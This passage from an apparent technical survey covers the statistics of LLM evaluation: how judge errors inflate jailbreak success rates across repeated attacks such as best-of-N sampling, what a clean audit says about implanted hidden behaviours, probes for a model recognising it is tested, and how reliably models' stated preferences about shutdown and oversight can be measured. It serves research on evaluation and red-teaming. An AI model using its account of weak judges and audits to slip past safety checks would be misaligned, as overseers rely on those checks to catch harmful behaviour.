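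Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. At the other extreme, if the judge always misreads the responses to 1% of the requests and makes no other errors, the false success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the pipeline makes. Evaluators therefore need to measure specificity on the complete procedure, for example by running every attempt on a model whose responses people have confirmed to be harmless. If they relied on single responses instead, keeping false successes below 5% over 100 independent attempts would require a judge with a false-positive rate of no more than about 0.05%. Confirming that rate would take about 5,800 harmless responses without one false flag.

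Repetition also exposes real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three judges reported a success. With 100 responses per request, the search for refusal phrases reported success on 100% of the requests, the trained classifier on 80% and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the true figure at roughly 42%. The researcher had no written criteria, but the estimate suggests that more than half of the successes reported by the phrase search were false and most of those reported by the Qwen3 judge were real.

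A success that took many attempts deserves more suspicion than one that came quickly. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows this for programs that check mathematical solutions, where the share of passes that were false rose with the number of samples needed to get one. The same applies to a judge with a 1% false-positive rate. If it flags one in ten responses to a request, about 9% of those flags are false. If it flags one in 50, about half are false, and if it flags one in 100, its errors alone could explain every flag. Pipelines should therefore record how many attempts each success took.

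### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked reported successes against 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and used them on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They ran five types of attack:

- repeating the plain request;
- optimising text added to the request;
- the same optimisation with a judge's scores as feedback;
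- *best-of-N sampling*, which tries up to 10,000 altered versions and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful;
- having a second language model revise the request.

People rated each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

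They then tested four judges, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). It varied with the attack, the tested model and the request:

- **Attack.** On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC was 0.64 for optimised text and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, when the optimisation used a judge's feedback.
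- **Tested model.** On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Judges generally found the smaller models slightly harder.
- **Request.** On the 41 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy was 70%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose those requests using the same labels.

How hard responses are to judge also depends on the combination of attack and tested model. Responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama 3.1 8B but considerably easier for Gemma 3 27B. An evaluator therefore can't measure error rates separately for each attack and each model and then combine them.

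The comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that already look harmful. Before any labelling, the researchers ran another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and kept only the responses it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If a judge correctly labels all 900 refusals in a set of 1,000 responses and 55 of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The study shows that judges are bad at telling genuine successes from false ones among the filtered responses. That matters most for attacks like best-of-N sampling, where a few harmful-looking responses out of thousands can decide the result.

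Labelling only flagged responses also means the data can't be used to estimate StrongREJECT's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many harmful responses it passed as safe.

The labels provide StrongREJECT's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, which gives a precision of 22%. The paper gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer on the 1-to-5 scale, which fits the counts. The 22% is an average over very different attacks and models, so it is not a general figure for StrongREJECT.

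### Correcting by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates with a simple formula:

corrected rate = raw rate × precision.

In the paper's main example, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate of any attack before the correction and the lowest after it. Someone comparing raw rates would have chosen the attack that benefited most from the judge's mistakes.

For single attempts, precision equals q1·θ/p, so multiplying it by the raw rate p leaves q1·θ, the share of responses that are harmful and that the judge flags. This is a lower limit on the true rate, as is a count of probe flags that people have confirmed. The judge in the earlier worked example gives a raw rate of 23.5% when the true rate is 5%. Its precision is 19%, so the corrected rate is 4.5%, close to the true rate. But if a judge had a sensitivity of 0.06, the lowest that Gao found, and raised no false alarms,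 a model that complies half the time would have a raw rate of 3%. Precision would be 100%, so the correction would leave the 3% unchanged.

Precision also depends on how often the model complies. The judge in the example has a precision of 82% when half the responses are harmful. Applying that figure when only 5% are harmful would give a corrected rate of 19%, almost four times the true rate. The labels used to estimate precision therefore have to come from the same model and attack being tested. If people check a random sample of the judge's flags from that model and attack, the estimate of q1·θ is sound however bad the judge is.

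With repeated attempts, the formula suits a pipeline that stops at the first flag. If a request has several flags, the chance that at least one is a genuine success is higher than the precision of a single flag. At a precision of 22%, ten independent flags would give a 92% chance of at least one genuine success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flags per request. But flags on the same request can share a cause. A judge that mistakes a quoted phrase for compliance may make the same mistake on all ten responses. I would rather have a person read the flagged responses to each request until they find a genuine success or have read them all, and then report the share of requests with a confirmed success.

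### What a clean report is worth

A pipeline can also find nothing in a model that does have a fault. How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on two rates. Here q1 is the pipeline's chance of finding the fault in a model that has it, and q0 is its chance of reporting nothing for a model that doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a fault after a clean report = odds before × (1 − q1)/q0.

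In AuditBench, an auditor using only ordinary chat found the implanted behaviour 35.5% of the time. Suppose such an auditor never raises a false alarm, and 10% of models have a hidden behaviour. Of 1,000 models, 100 have one, and the auditor misses it in 64.5 of them on average. The other 900 also get clean reports. The probability that a model with a clean report has a hidden behaviour is therefore 64.5/964.5, or 6.7%, compared with 10% before the audit.

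The calculation assumes no false alarms, which is optimistic. If the auditor wrongly reported a behaviour in 20% of the sound models, only 720 of them would get clean reports, and the probability would be 8.2%. A better tool helps only moderately. With the 58.0% success rate of AuditBench's best configuration and no false alarms, a clean report would lower the probability to 4.5%.

Repeating the audit helps only with behaviours that the auditor sometimes finds. If the auditor found each behaviour 35.5% of the time, six independent clean audits would reduce the probability to 0.8%. If it instead finds half of the behaviours 71% of the time and never finds the other half, the average is still 35.5%, but the probability stays above 5.2% however many audits come back clean. Detecting the behaviours it never finds requires different methods.

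*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that a high attack success rate does not make a clean report convincing. Suppose two campaigns each succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but one also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%. If a model initially has a 10% probability of being unsafe, a clean result lowers that probability to 1.2% with the first campaign but only to 6.9% with the second. Evaluators need to run a campaign on both unsafe and acceptable reference models to know which kind they have. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, notes that laboratories routinely build models with the relevant capability but almost never publish how often their procedures detect it.

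If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

If a model gives no harmful responses to a fixed set of 520 independent requests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. But many sets contain variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, a set provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent requests, which would raise the limit to roughly 2%.

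The limit also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If the judge's sensitivity is q1, the limit has to be divided by q1. With Gao's chat-model judges, zero flags in 520 independent requests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9% for the most sensitive judge and 9.6% for the least sensitive.

Rarer harms take far more requests to test for. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's rate of harm is at some worrying level or half that. Kaur calculates that 458 requests with no harmful response shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate if the worrying level is 1%, but the same shift takes 46,049 requests if it is 0.01%. A campaign that separates safe from unsafe models well is much more efficient. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, one run that finds no harm provides as much evidence as about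 4,400 harmless responses when the worrying level is 0.1%.

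## Prompt wording and settings: splitting the spread in scores

A red-team set built from a few templates provides less information than its size suggests, and so does a benchmark that asks every question in only one wording. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator must vary it, and must first decide which variations still count as the same test.

### What to average and what to report separately

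Li and Ni use the word *facet* for any feature of an evaluation that could have been different, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options or the number of solved examples. They sort facets by whether evaluators name the setting when they report a result. Evaluators don't report "accuracy with the third wording", and any sensible wording could stand in for another, so wordings are *replicates*, and the evaluator averages over them. The number of solved examples is a *protocol*, with its own target quantity and result, because papers report "two-shot accuracy", meaning accuracy when two solved examples come before each question. Li and Ni sort the facets before the analysis so that nobody can choose the treatment that favours a particular model.

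Two prompts are interchangeable only if they pose the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires replicates to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

Li and Ni show how averaging over a protocol can go wrong. They tested 15 small open models on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, using their 16 combinations of wording and option order. They ran every combination with no solved examples (zero-shot) and again with two. The table gives average accuracy for two of the models.

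| | Zero-shot | Two-shot | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.5% | 67.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.7% | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B's lead | −3.8 points | +16.6 points | +6.4 points |

Qwen2-1.5B is the better model on average, but the average doesn't show that it loses in one of the two settings. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models, and comparing averages gave a single winner in 15 of them.

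However, 15 of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, and on ARC-Easy the cause seems to be the layout of the examples. Li and Ni had put the two examples in the same message as the question. When they presented them as earlier turns of the conversation instead, Llama's two-shot accuracy with the options in their original order rose from 67% to 89%, which would put it back ahead of Qwen2-1.5B if Qwen stayed near 84%. A report should therefore state how the prompt presents the examples as well as how many it includes.

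When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a facet as a protocol, because wrongly averaging over it would be the worse mistake. They name a winner only if its lead is statistically significant in every protocol. In simulations where both protocols agreed, this procedure found the right winner for 89.5% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% when scores were averaged across protocols. Where the protocols disagreed, averaging produced a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, while their procedure never did.

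### Splitting the variance

Once the replicates are settled, generalizability theory can show where the spread in scores comes from. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + item + prompt + (model × item) + (model × prompt) + (item × prompt) + residual.

The model term is how much better or worse a model does than the average model, and it is usually what an evaluator wants to know. The item and prompt terms are how much easier or harder a question or wording is for every model. The terms with a multiplication sign are *interactions*. A large model × prompt term, for example, means different wordings suit different models. The residual is whatever remains, including chance differences between repeated runs.

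Researchers estimate each term's variance by giving every model every item in every wording and comparing averages. If they run each combination only once, they can't separate the three-way interaction from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks scored by language models, therefore uses three runs.

If two models answer the same I items in the same P wordings, the item and prompt terms cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The interactions do not, so the variance of the difference is

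2 × [ V(model × item)/I + V(model × prompt)/P + V(residual)/(I·P) ],

where V stands for the variance of a term. The middle term doesn't contain I, so extra items leave it unchanged. Suppose V(model × prompt) is 9 squared percentage points, which means that a wording typically helps or hurts a particular model by 3 points, and the other two variances are 1,000 each, a plausible size for questions marked right or wrong. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the smallest lead that would be significant.

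| Items | Wordings | Answers per model | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3.9 points |

The second and third designs require the same resources, but only the third can detect a lead of 5 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls running more items "futile" against this kind of error.

Prompt wording also affects probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a common way of measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find a direction in the activations by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that don't, but they have no rule for choosing the announcement. Directions built from two different announcements were far less alike than directions built from one announcement on separate halves of the items. The models'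 ranking also changed with the prompt, so adding items can't fix a comparison based on one prompt.

The prompt term cancels only if every model is given the same wordings. Li and Ni tested this by comparing each model with itself, using half of its 16 combinations on each side, so that any winner was false. The comparison that averages over protocols produced a false winner in 18.7% of these tests, and the stricter procedure produced one in 3.6%. Two laboratories that each use their own template make the same kind of comparison when they compare their published scores.

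### Reliability and the number of replicates

The *reliability* of a score, already used for judges, also shows how many replicates an evaluator needs. If τ² is the variance of the true differences between the models or test items measured, and σ² is the variance that one replicate adds, the reliability of a score from one replicate is

ρ₁ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Averaging K replicates divides σ² by K. Substituting this into the definition gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

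ρ_K = K·ρ₁ / [1 + (K − 1)·ρ₁].

The formula is easier to use in terms of the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ), because it is proportional to K. A reliability of 0.20 corresponds to a ratio of 0.25. Sixteen replicates raise the ratio to 4, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80.

Li and Ni calculated the reliability of item difficulty, which matters to anyone who wants to pick out a benchmark's hard questions. With one combination of wording and option order, it was at most 0.65 for every model on ARC-Easy. At least a third of the apparent differences in difficulty would therefore not reappear under another combination. Averaging over 32 combinations raised the reliability to 0.91 or more in all the cases on three other benchmarks where it had started at 0.2 or above. (The 32 include both zero-shot and two-shot prompts, which by their own rule Li and Ni would keep apart.)

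An estimate of reliability can be very poor when the things measured are models, because studies seldom include many of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.251 for a combined safety score, estimated from five models, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Five models are too few to tell whether the combined score is worthless or very good.

### How much of an AI preference comes from the questionnaire?

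Some researchers ask models what they prefer, to learn whether the models have interests that deserve consideration. Their findings conflict, but nobody could say why, because the studies used different models, questions and methods. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and questions fixed and changed only the method.

Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing one. Each outcome went through five instruments:

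- a choice between two described situations;
- a prediction of which situation the model would choose;
- a points game in which one option carries a cost, described in numbers, that rises until the model gives up the points;
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words;
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another.

With five repetitions, this took 11,400 scored elicitations, which Hung converted into up to 3,000 scores. The five instruments use different units, so Hung put the scores for each model and instrument on a common scale. This removes any overall difference between models and leaves only how each model orders the outcomes.

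| Source of variation | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Some outcomes score higher across all models and instruments | 0.1883 |
| Instrument × outcome | Some outcomes score higher on one instrument, whichever model answers | 0.3124 |
| Model × outcome | Preferences a model shows on every instrument | 0.0279 |
| Model × instrument × outcome | Preferences a model shows only on particular instruments | 0.1963 |
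| Residual | Differences between repetitions | 0.3279 |

Only the third and fourth rows describe lasting differences between models. The fourth makes up 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6% of their total, so most of the apparent difference between models' preferences changes with the instrument.

Noise alone would produce a share above zero, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences and the instruments did not affect them. The simulated share averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5%. The real share, 87.6%, is far higher, although not all of it is an effect of the instrument.

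The reliability of a model's ordering of the outcomes, averaged over five instruments and five repetitions, follows from the same variances:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of instruments needed to raise this reliability to 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases. The number of instruments grows in proportion to the ratio r/(1 − r), where r is the reliability. This ratio is 0.534 at a reliability of 0.348 and 4 at 0.80, which is 7.5 times as large. The study would therefore need 7.5 × 5 = 37.5 instruments, rounded up to 38. Doubling the repetitions instead would raise the reliability only from 0.348 to 0.378.

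The figure of 38 is much less certain than it looks from its derivation. When Hung left out one instrument, one model or a group of four outcomes, the 87.6% share ranged from 77.7% to 93.4%. Variation between instruments accounts for 28 of the 38 at the main estimate, but it would account for about 14 at 77.7% and about 57 at 93.4%, not counting differences between repetitions.

All these figures also come from only five of the eight models. The method needs a complete set of scores, so Hung excluded Hermes, Claude and Llama. Hermes often hit the length limit before giving a usable answer. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests and, when asked for a trading rate, answered zero in every reply Hung could score, which left nothing to rank. Such responses could reflect something about a model, so the remaining five may not be typical.

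The low reliability could mean that the instruments measure one underlying preference poorly, or that they measure different things. They use different answer formats and scoring methods, so they would not count as replicates under Messing's conditions. A forced choice and a trading rate, for example, could be separate protocols, each with its own correct answer. The projection to 38 also assumes that new instruments would differ from each other as much as the present ones do. The forced choice and the prediction of that choice ordered the outcomes almost identically on average (a correlation of 0.99), so 33 more variations on a forced choice would add very little.

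The differences between models were much more reliable for some outcomes than the average. Reliability was 0.894 for human oversight and zero for four outcomes, including memory and leaving a distressing conversation. The 0.894 is probably too high because it is the highest of 15 estimates from five models, but these results still support a claim about a model's attitude to oversight more than one about its wish to be remembered.

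### Does the sensitivity belong to the model or to the scoring?

The older argument about prompt sensitivity concerns much smaller changes than the differences between Hung's instruments. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered only details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. These changes shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 points. Over 53 tasks and several models, the typical gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. People still cite the 76 points, but the result is now mainly of historical interest because it is the most extreme case and comes from a model released in 2023. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues also scored the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than the text it wrote.

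Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that traditional scoring methods cause much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and compared traditional scoring with a language-model judge that checked each written answer against the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent across templates with the judge, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

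A judge could in principle hide real sensitivity to prompt wording. If its error rates are the same for every template, it multiplies the spread in accuracy by J. But J would have to be about 0.02 to reduce the spread from 0.28 to 0.005, and this judge agreed closely with human annotators, which it could not have done with so low a J. Rule-based scoring can also work well. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

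Messing found a similar effect with one careless wording on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers and many hit the length limit. The prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score when this wording was excluded, and 70% when it was included and the cut-off answers were marked wrong. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that probability scoring also exaggerates differences between languages. Four large open models had gaps of 3.0 to 7.3 points between their English and Spanish scores on ARC-Challenge, and the gaps shrank when each answer option received the score of the best of several paraphrases.

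But some sensitivity remains after better scoring. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Accuracy stayed steady because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. On GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test, the rankings of the four open models correlated at 0.50 between templates even when the judge scored the answers.

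Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that models themselves are sensitive to prompt wording, in *Brittlebench*. They added typos, merged words, stray characters and irrelevant context to standard questions, and found that 99.8% of a sample still contained everything needed to answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

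| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

Taking the worst change in each group exaggerates the typical loss. Newer models have also replaced all three. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers to the changed prompts. Because they ran each prompt only once, they describe that share as an upper limit that includes chance.

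These results fit with those of Hua and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. Changing the template did little harm in Hua and colleagues' tests, and paraphrasing did little harm to most models in *Brittlebench*. The larger losses came from damaged text, which is harder to read. The developer of a public chatbot may need to know its accuracy on misspelled questions, but by Li and Ni's rule, measuring that is a separate protocol.

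Other researchers have looked for the cause inside models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, gave small open models the same questions in different templates. They found that the activations for two equivalent prompts moved further apart from layer to layer, where an image classifier mostly draws similar inputs together. They also derived a limit on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts h₀ and h₁:

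|difference in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The limit is approximate, and a high limit allows a large difference but doesn't prove that one occurs. Part of the growing distance may also come from larger activations in later layers, since Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's activations to equal length but evidently not the language models'. Their intervention is better evidence, because the models became less sensitive when they forced the two sets of activations to match at one layer.

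Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs", jointly change the probability of the right answer. Even when a new prompt template left the answer unchanged, the effects of most of the important combinations reversed or changed by more than a factor of two. Among 50 open models, larger and fine-tuned ones tended to be more stable. This instability could make a model less dependable on new questions, but it does not change the benchmark score if the answers stay the same.

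Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of this sensitivity to prompts that barely state the task. With ten minimal prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. With ten prompts that explained the task and listed the possible answers, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On a news-sorting task, however, clear instructions often made the results both worse and more variable. Linear probes could read the answer from the activations about equally well with either kind of prompt, so the differences in scores seem to arise mostly in the last layers, where the model turns what it has computed into a word. This doesn't contradict Liu and Chu, because activations can change a lot without losing the information that a probe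 reads.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations on a benchmark by saving the models' written answers and rescoring them with a better method. If the spread between wordings mostly disappears, the scoring caused most of it, and if the spread remains, the models did answer differently. Li and Ni's reversal on ARC-Easy deserves this check because they scored each model by its most probable option letter rather than its written answer. Opinion and personality questionnaires are harder to check because they have no correct answers to score against. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) still finds that the prompt substantially affects the questionnaire answers of open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

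### Correcting a correlation

Noise from prompts also weakens correlations, for instance between a model's size and its measured awareness of being tested. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two scores' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ_X·ρ_Y).

If two scores correlate at 0.40 and each has a reliability of 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.64 = 0.63. If the estimated reliabilities are instead 0.05 and 0.08, the corrected correlation is 6.3, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

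Li and Ni's impossible results for 70 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection, arose this way. One of their two difficulty scores measured the size of a network's errors early in training, and the other measured how much its confidence fluctuated. With only two training runs, some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the largest estimated correlation was about 24,000.

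Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite when the correlation and the reliabilities are computed from separate training runs. The square of the corrected value is proportional to 1/ρ_X. Suppose the estimate of ρ_X can fall anywhere just above zero. Estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 are then a tenth as common as those between 0.01 and 0.1, but their values of 1/ρ_X are ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average of 1/ρ_X. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds that amount again, so the average is infinite. In practice, more data makes extreme corrected values less likely, because estimates near zero become extremely rare unless the true reliability is itself close to zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is unstable for a similar reason when J is small.

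Li and Ni therefore correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. They divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence range, which keeps the correction small. If either reliability fails the test, they report the uncorrected correlation and say that they declined to correct it.

In simulations with 50 units, three replicates and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule declined to correct the correlation in 87% of runs and was no more accurate than leaving it uncorrected. With 500 units, it reduced the typical error from 0.32 to 0.22. The rule's caution leads to larger errors when the true correlation is high. With a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 units, its typical error was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for a less cautious method. Studies that correlate scores across models rarely include even 50 models, so they will usually have to report the uncorrected correlation.

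The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, which makes the observed correlation too high, so they took the scores from different runs. The correction then raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88 with all 50,000 training images. Two benchmark scores obtained with the same prompt wordings could also have correlated errors.

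### One interval for the whole pipeline

Most published confidence intervals cover only the choice of test items, and some cover only repeated runs of the same items. Messing's method, *total evaluation error*, adds the choice of prompt and judge. For N items, V prompt wordings and M judges, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

V(item)/N + V(prompt)/V + V(judge)/M + V(item × judge)/(N·M) + V(prompt × judge)/(V·M),

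where V followed by brackets is the variance of a term. The full formula has further terms for the other interactions, temperature and repeated runs. The evaluator estimates each variance in a small pilot study that crosses all the facets, then adds up the terms and reports the average ± 1.96 times the square root of the total. Since the formula works for any N, V and M, it also predicts which change to the design would narrow the interval most.

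Messing tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 141 responses, three judges and five wordings of the judges' prompt, which is part of a judge's configuration.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a category of harm | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | under 0.5% |

Adding items would not reduce the judge and prompt × judge terms, which make up 56% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would narrow the interval by at most about a quarter. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding items was the right first step.

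In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the correct intervals were two to three times as wide. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena matches, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. Messing's interval consistently contained the target at least 95% of the time.

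The target in that simulation was the average verdict of three judges over five wordings, not the users' votes. Messing says finding out which judge is right still requires trusted labels. Three judges are also a small sample for estimating how much judges in general differ. Messing works for MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, but the result does not make the benchmark look good.

The interval's width also depends on what counts as a replicate. Messing recalculated the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks using a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard, while Messing's overlap for all 16, partly because Messing treats the harness as a replicate. The leaderboard scores that Messing compared all come from one named harness, so the harness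 is a protocol by Li and Ni's rule. The wider interval is right for someone who wants to know which model is better with harnesses in general, but too wide for someone who will use that harness.

The same choice arises with judges. If a report claims only to give a named judge's verdicts, its interval should not include variation between judges. A report that claims to measure safety should include that variation, unless people have labelled a random sample of the answers. With those labels, PPI++ gives the true rate on average whichever judge is used, so a different judge would change only the width of its interval. Prompt wording still adds uncertainty, because labels on the answers to one wording do not show how the model would have answered another.

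## Evaluating without trustworthy ground truth

All the corrections so far need someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a long proof or a research plan, an evaluator may have no such person, or may not trust the people available. The evaluator can still draw some conclusions, but they rest on assumptions that the judge's verdicts can't confirm.

Suppose a yes-or-no judge passes 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's. Assume that it has the same error rates on both models and does better than chance, so J is above zero. Each reading equals (1 − q0) + J·θ, and subtracting one from the other gives

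θ_A − θ_B = (0.70 − 0.60)/J.

A is therefore the better model whatever J is, but the size of its lead is unknown: it is 0.10 if J = 1 and 0.20 if J = 0.5. Even knowing J would not determine the two true rates. With J = 0.5, they could be 1.0 and 0.8 if the judge passes 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, or 0.4 and 0.2 if it passes all correct answers and half the wrong ones.

Scoring more models with the same judge narrows the possibilities. J cancels out of the ratio of any two gaps between readings, so a third model with a reading of 0.65 is truly halfway between A and B. Readings also can't fall below 1 − q0 or rise above q1, a range of width J. If other models' readings range from 0.20 to 0.90, J must be at least 0.70, and A's true lead over B is at most 0.14.

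### Error rates as corners

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) present this reasoning geometrically in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. The judge's false-positive rate and sensitivity are the two ends of a segment on the line from 0 to 1. Every model's reading lies on this segment, and the model's true rate is the reading's distance from the false-positive rate divided by the segment's length. An evaluator without labels knows the readings but not where the segment's ends are. Moving the ends stretches or shifts the scale without changing the order of the readings.

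Their first theorem covers yes-or-no scoring. The order of the models is identifiable under either of two sets of conditions:

1. One judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model.
2. At least two judges grade at least four models, and each judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model except itself.

The second set accounts for self-preference by excluding each judge's verdicts on its own answers. Two models that are not judges, C and D, then provide a common scale. Suppose judge 1 scores C at 0.50, D at 0.60 and judge 2 at 0.65, so judge 2's lead over C is 1.5 times D's lead over C. Judge 2 scores C at 0.40, D at 0.60 and judge 1 at 0.68, so judge 1's lead over C is only 1.4 times D's. Judge 2 is therefore the better model, even though its raw score of 0.65 is lower than judge 1's 0.68.

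If error rates vary freely between models, a single judge is certain to rank two models correctly only when three conditions hold: its sensitivity is at least as high on the better model as on the worse one, its false-positive rate is too, and its sensitivity on the better model exceeds its false-positive rate on the worse one. A judge that accepts wrong answers more often from the weaker model can therefore reverse the order.

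With three grades, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner is the mix of grades the judge gives to answers with one true grade, and each model's point is an average of the corners, weighted by the model's true share of each grade. The share of a model's answers that deserve grade 1 equals the area of the triangle formed by the model's point and the corners for grades 2 and 3, divided by the area of the whole triangle. Moving a corner can change these areas by different amounts for different models, so it can change how the models rank.

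The second theorem is that, with three or more grades, nobody can tell from the judges' grades how some models rank, whether by the share of any one grade or by the average grade. The theorem holds for any number of judges, even if every judge has constant error rates and becomes less likely to give the lowest grade as the true grade rises.

A small example shows how this happens. A judge gives 20% of model A's answers grade 1, 60% grade 2 and 20% grade 3. For model B, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Two different judges could have produced exactly these figures:

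| The judge's only error | A's true average | B's true average |
|---|---|---|
| Gives grade 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve 1 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Gives grade 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve 3 | 2.05 | 2.10 |

In the first row, the judge gives grade 1 to four fifths of the answers that deserve it. Since 20% of A's answers received grade 1, 25% deserve it, 55% deserve grade 2 and 20% deserve grade 3, for an average of 1.95. A is better if the judge is too lenient with bad answers, and B is better if the judge is too harsh with good ones. More test items would not show which judge produced the grades.

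The theorem still allows some comparisons. If one model gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, they rank in the same order under almost any plausible judge. Switching to pass/fail grading doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge's error rates may then depend on each model's mix of near misses and hopeless answers, just as they depended on the mix of long and short answers.

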